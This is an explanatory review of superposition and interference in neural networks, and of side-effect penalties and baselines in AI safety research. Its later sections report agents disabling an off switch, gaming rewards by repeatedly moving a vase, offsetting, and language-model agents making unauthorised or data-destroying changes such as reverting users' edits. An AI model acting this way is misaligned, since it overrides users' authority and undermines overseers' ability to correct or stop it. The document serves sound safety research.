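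Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples in general. Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is weaker. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of its more robust versions more accurately. This might be because those versions had fewer overlapping features, but there could be other reasons. Bereska and colleagues (2025) counted features another way and found that the count sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

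Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used a classifier simple enough for them to calculate the best attack. It compresses the input with a matrix $E$ and then scores each class $i$ by a dot product with a vector $w_i$. The most efficient way to raise class $a$'s score relative to class $b$'s is to change the input in the direction

$$E^\top(w_a-w_b).$$

In the trained models, each class's input direction lined up with its scoring vector. The best attack therefore also adds small amounts of unrelated classes, depending on how much their directions overlap with $w_a - w_b$.

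Attacks found by standard search methods closely matched the calculated direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks on one model worked on another only 5% of the time when the two models' features were arranged differently, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data led to similar arrangements. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the model as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

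These controls are strong evidence that interference can cause adversarial examples in small models. The evidence from larger networks is only correlational. In vision transformers trained on small photographs, attacks followed the pattern of interference more closely as Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output. But they measured interference only at the output, and they don't claim that adversarial examples require interference.

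### How much interference do real networks contain?

Much of the early case for superposition came from neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped find some of those examples, now thinks researchers misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

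Cammarata's audits looked at when neurons activate and what they do in the network. The percentages are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations the audits include and what counts as one job. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one idea branching out, but another researcher might count several. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

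*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates both for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

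Both results are about neurons, but whether features interfere depends on the directions that represent them. If a layer of two neurons stores one feature along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and another along $(0.71, -0.71)$, each neuron responds to both features. The features still don't interfere, because their directions are at right angles.

Neurons can interfere with each other even if each one represents a single feature. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. If 12,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, their vectors have to overlap. By the overlap bound, if the vectors have length 1, each neuron's squared overlaps with the others sum to at least 2 on average. Single-feature neurons might make a sparse autoencoder unnecessary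 for some purposes, but they wouldn't remove the interference weights between neurons in different layers.

The effect of these overlaps depends partly on how many neurons are active together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the specialised neurons of another Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. More active neurons mean more possible interference, though larger models usually also have wider residual streams.

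Interference can be measured more directly in the output layer of a language model, because that layer has one direction for every token in the vocabulary and usually far fewer dimensions. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in several open models. If the directions are spread evenly, the average squared overlap is about $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, and their theory predicts that the part of the loss due to interference also falls as $1/m$. The models' losses fell roughly as $1/m^{0.91}$, which is close to the prediction, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure interference in the layers before the output.

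## Why would an agent penalised for side effects block changes it did not cause?

An agent has a reason to block other people's changes if its penalty depends on how much the world has changed, whoever changed it. The designer of the penalty $\beta\, d(S_t; S'_t)$ chooses a baseline $S'_t$ and a deviation measure $d$. In the 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that interference comes from the choice of baseline.

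### How the penalty measures change

Relative reachability treats a change as a loss of options. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In a world without chance, this is $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps on the quickest route and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, it is 0. The deviation measure is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ states, with gains counted as zero:

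$$d=\frac1n\sum_{s}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(R(S'_t;s)-R(S_t;s)\big).$$

A room with two vases has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With $\gamma_r=1$, reachability depends only on whether a route to a state exists. An agent that starts with both vases intact can reach all four states. If it breaks one vase, it can still reach two of them, and the deviation is $\tfrac12$. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is $\tfrac34$.

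A simpler measure, unreachability, is $1-R(S_t;S'_t)$. It depends only on how hard the baseline state is to reach, so it equals 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both. A third measure, attainable utility, was proposed by Turner and colleagues and replaces the reachability of states with the reward the agent could collect under a range of other reward functions.

Relative reachability leads to the sushi problem when the baseline is the starting state. Once a diner eats a dish of sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, and the formula counts all those states as losses. The agent can keep more of them reachable by taking the dish off the conveyor belt before the diner eats it.

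### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

One remedy is to compare the world with what it would be like if the agent had done nothing since the start, which is called the inaction baseline. The diner eats the sushi in both worlds, so the states with sushi are unreachable from both, and the agent is not penalised for their loss.

But the inaction baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase on a conveyor belt that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If the agent did nothing, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With $\gamma_r<1$, the agent keeps receiving a small penalty because it is a few steps away from states with a broken vase, while the baseline world is already in one. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the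 reward and put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is penalised once for the removal and gains nothing by putting the vase back. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compares the outcomes. An agent that puts a vase on a belt is therefore penalised when it does so, even though the vase breaks later.

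Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, using tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the behaviour the designers wanted, and 0 means the behaviour they wanted to avoid. The results for relative reachability with $\gamma_r=0.99$, counting only losses, were:

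| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt (score 0) | Leaves the vase off the belt |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone (near-optimal) | Puts the vase back (score 0) |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone (near-optimal) | Leaves the vase off the belt |

Attainable utility gave the same results on Sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without disturbing the sushi, so it had no reason to prefer either route and sometimes took the wrong one. Even a tiny penalty is enough to make an agent prefer one of two equally good routes, so the scores of 0 show the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

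Unreachability with the starting-state baseline didn't cause interference, but only because the penalty had no influence on the agent's choices. The agent could never return to the exact starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld. Even an agent that pushes the sushi off the belt can't put it back at the start of the belt. If blocking a change kept the starting state within reach, unreachability would reward interference too.

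### A formal definition

Until 2020, researchers mostly explained interference by example. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a definition. They start from a baseline policy $\pi'$, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent should depart from it only to complete its task. So they set the task reward to zero and look at the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, the part meant to discourage side effects. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

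$$W_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher value than $\pi'$.

Their own auxiliary reward is a bonus for staying able to do other things later. Each possible future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, and it comes up with probability $F(i)$. If the agent needs $N_i(s)$ steps to reach that state from $s$, the task is worth $V_i(s)=\gamma^{N_i(s)}$, or 0 if the agent can't reach it. At each step before the current task ends, the agent receives

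$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s).$$

The paper's smallest example has two states. We can think of $x_0$ as "the dish is there" and $x_1$ as "someone has eaten it". By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and stays there, but the agent can block the change and remain in $x_0$. One future task requires $x_0$ and the other requires $x_1$. Let the two tasks be equally likely, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$.

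In $x_0$, the agent has already reached one goal and is one step from the other, so its bonus is $0.1\times(0.5\times1+0.5\times0.9)=0.095$ per step. In $x_1$, it can never return to $x_0$, so its bonus is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ per step. Both policies receive 0.095 at the start. The discounted weights of all later steps add up to 9, so blocking adds $9\times0.095=0.855$ over those steps and the default adds $9\times0.05=0.45$. Blocking gives a larger total bonus unless the task that requires $x_1$ is at least ten times as likely as the other one.

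To remove the incentive to block changes, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent could have completed it too. In a deterministic environment, this replaces $V_i(s)$ with the smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(s')$, where $s'$ is the reference agent's state. In the example, the reference agent moves to $x_1$ and can't return, so an agent that blocks the change gets nothing for the task that requires $x_0$. Its bonus falls to $0.1\times0.5\times0.9=0.045$ per step. Excluding the first term, which is the same for both policies, blocking now earns 0.405, while the default still earns 0.45.

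The general proof uses the same idea. On every task and at every step, the agent's credit can't exceed what the reference agent could achieve, and following the baseline policy earns exactly that much, so no other policy can do better. In deterministic environments, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so the paper mainly contributes a justification for that older measure.

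Krakovna and colleagues then ran a new version of Sushi in which the agent had to take a longer route to interfere. An agent that computed the future-task bonus exactly interfered once per episode without the baseline filter and never with it. An agent that learned to estimate the bonus with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it, averaged over 50 seeds. This is stronger evidence than the original Sushi result because the agent took a detour to interfere. However, they had set $\beta$ as high as they could without stopping the agent from doing its task, which makes such detours more likely.

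The proof doesn't extend to environments with random events. Suppose that in one case out of ten a person walks in and knocks over a vase. If the agent does nothing, and chance plays out separately for it and the reference agent, both have an intact vase with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. If the agent guards the vase, the probability rises to 0.9. Guarding the vase now earns more reward for future tasks that need it than doing nothing does, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both agents the same random events, so that the person walks in for both or for neither. A simulator can do this, but they say it is unclear how to do it in the real world.

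The definition also leaves out some cases of blocking. In one gridworld from the 2019 paper, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled it, while agents penalised for both losses and gains did not. Disabling the switch helps the agent finish its task, so it isn't necessarily interference under the formal definition, even though the designers probably wouldn't want it.

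### What it costs to remove the incentive

The stepwise baseline seemed the best choice in 2019 because it avoided both interference and offsetting. The 2020 paper gives a counterexample. An agent must open the door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside and break it. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, because the simulated future already contains the damage. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

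*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more dangerous case. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it stops. The agent was already penalised for the collision when it accelerated, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake.

Closing the door and braking are both useful forms of offsetting, so a baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to do either. The 2020 paper therefore returns to running the baseline policy from the start of the episode. Under this baseline, the door never opens and the vase survives, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

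But this also brings back the agent that returns the vase to the belt. Krakovna replies that the problem lies in the task reward. If the agent earned a reward at every step with the vase intact, rather than only once for removing it, it would lose more than it gained by putting the vase back. The reward in that gridworld was certainly fragile. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in an early version the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward.

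In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) don't think it is enough to reward the agent for keeping its work in place. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it ignore the side effects of keeping that work in place. Many tasks have no clear point of completion at which such a reward could begin. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline. Krakovna has suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, but on AXRP she described this kind of fix as ad hoc.

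A baseline that runs from the start can also give an agent a reason to block people's reactions to what it has done. Suppose an agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died. Anything the patient later eats or breaks would still exist in the inaction world, so the agent is penalised for its loss and has a reason to restrain the patient. The 2020 proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an agent with no task, which would not have cured the patient. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the definition doesn't specify how to rank policies once there is a task, Krakovna agreed that the definition wasn't the final answer.

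With the stepwise baseline, the patient's behaviour after the cure is part of the default, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with it. But the agent is still penalised in advance for the reactions it predicts, which could give it a reason to restrict people's options before it acts. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and compares the result with doing nothing for that window. It would then have a reason to close a door it has opened, but not to reverse old changes that people have come to rely on.

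All of these inaction baselines need a definition of "doing nothing", and sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road and stops steering, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car is no loss, so the stepwise baseline gives no penalty for it. Starting the baseline earlier doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

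Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, perhaps one that experts design for each task. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events the agent didn't cause. A safe driving policy would fix the coffee problem, but someone would have to specify a safe policy for every new setting, which is the kind of work the penalty was supposed to spare designers.

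Agents may also find ways to manipulate the comparison. In a reply to Vika, Stuart Armstrong argued that the stepwise baseline makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time, and his argument also covers the inaction and starting-state baselines. For example, a robot might be penalised for changes in how quickly it could reach a red button. Its task is to reach a blue button, and the direct route passes near the red one. If the robot can temporarily disable its ability to move towards the red button, it is penalised once for doing so and then takes the direct route without further penalty. Disabling that ability doesn't interfere with its task, which doesn't involve pressing the red button. The inconsistency goes away if the designer's model of the world includes the disabling action, but the robot still gains by disabling itself.

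### Tests on language-model agents

These experiments, from 2018 to 2020, used agents that learned in tiny worlds with an explicit penalty for side effects. Recent tests of side effects measure something else and mostly use language models that act through software tools.

*SABENCH*, a set of 201 office tasks, tests whether agents do only what the user has authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 language models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. For example, a model might comment on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. The evaluator scores a run by applying the model's own changes to the starting state. No one else changes anything, so the model has nothing to block.

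Other tests measure whether agents can repair damage, which is more like shutting the door than taking the sushi. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system with snapshots that agents can return to. With it, agents found and reversed hidden destructive side effects in 8 of 11 tasks. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored software environments to the moment just after an agent's mistake and had 12 models continue from there. The best model fully recovered in only 16% of cases without help and 27% with repair guidance. Dokme and colleagues cite relative reachability as a forerunner and also check whether the agent leaves protected parts of the environment intact.

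The closest match comes from coding agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they found a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also built an evaluation of whether models preserve users' changes, and later ran it on GPT-5.5.

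An agent that reverts someone else's edit blocks a change it didn't cause, but OpenAI doesn't attribute this behaviour to a side-effect penalty. A model may revert a conflicting edit because the edit gets in the way of its task. To measure interference in the 2020 sense, a test would need to have other people make changes irrelevant to the agent's task and count how often the agent undoes or prevents them.
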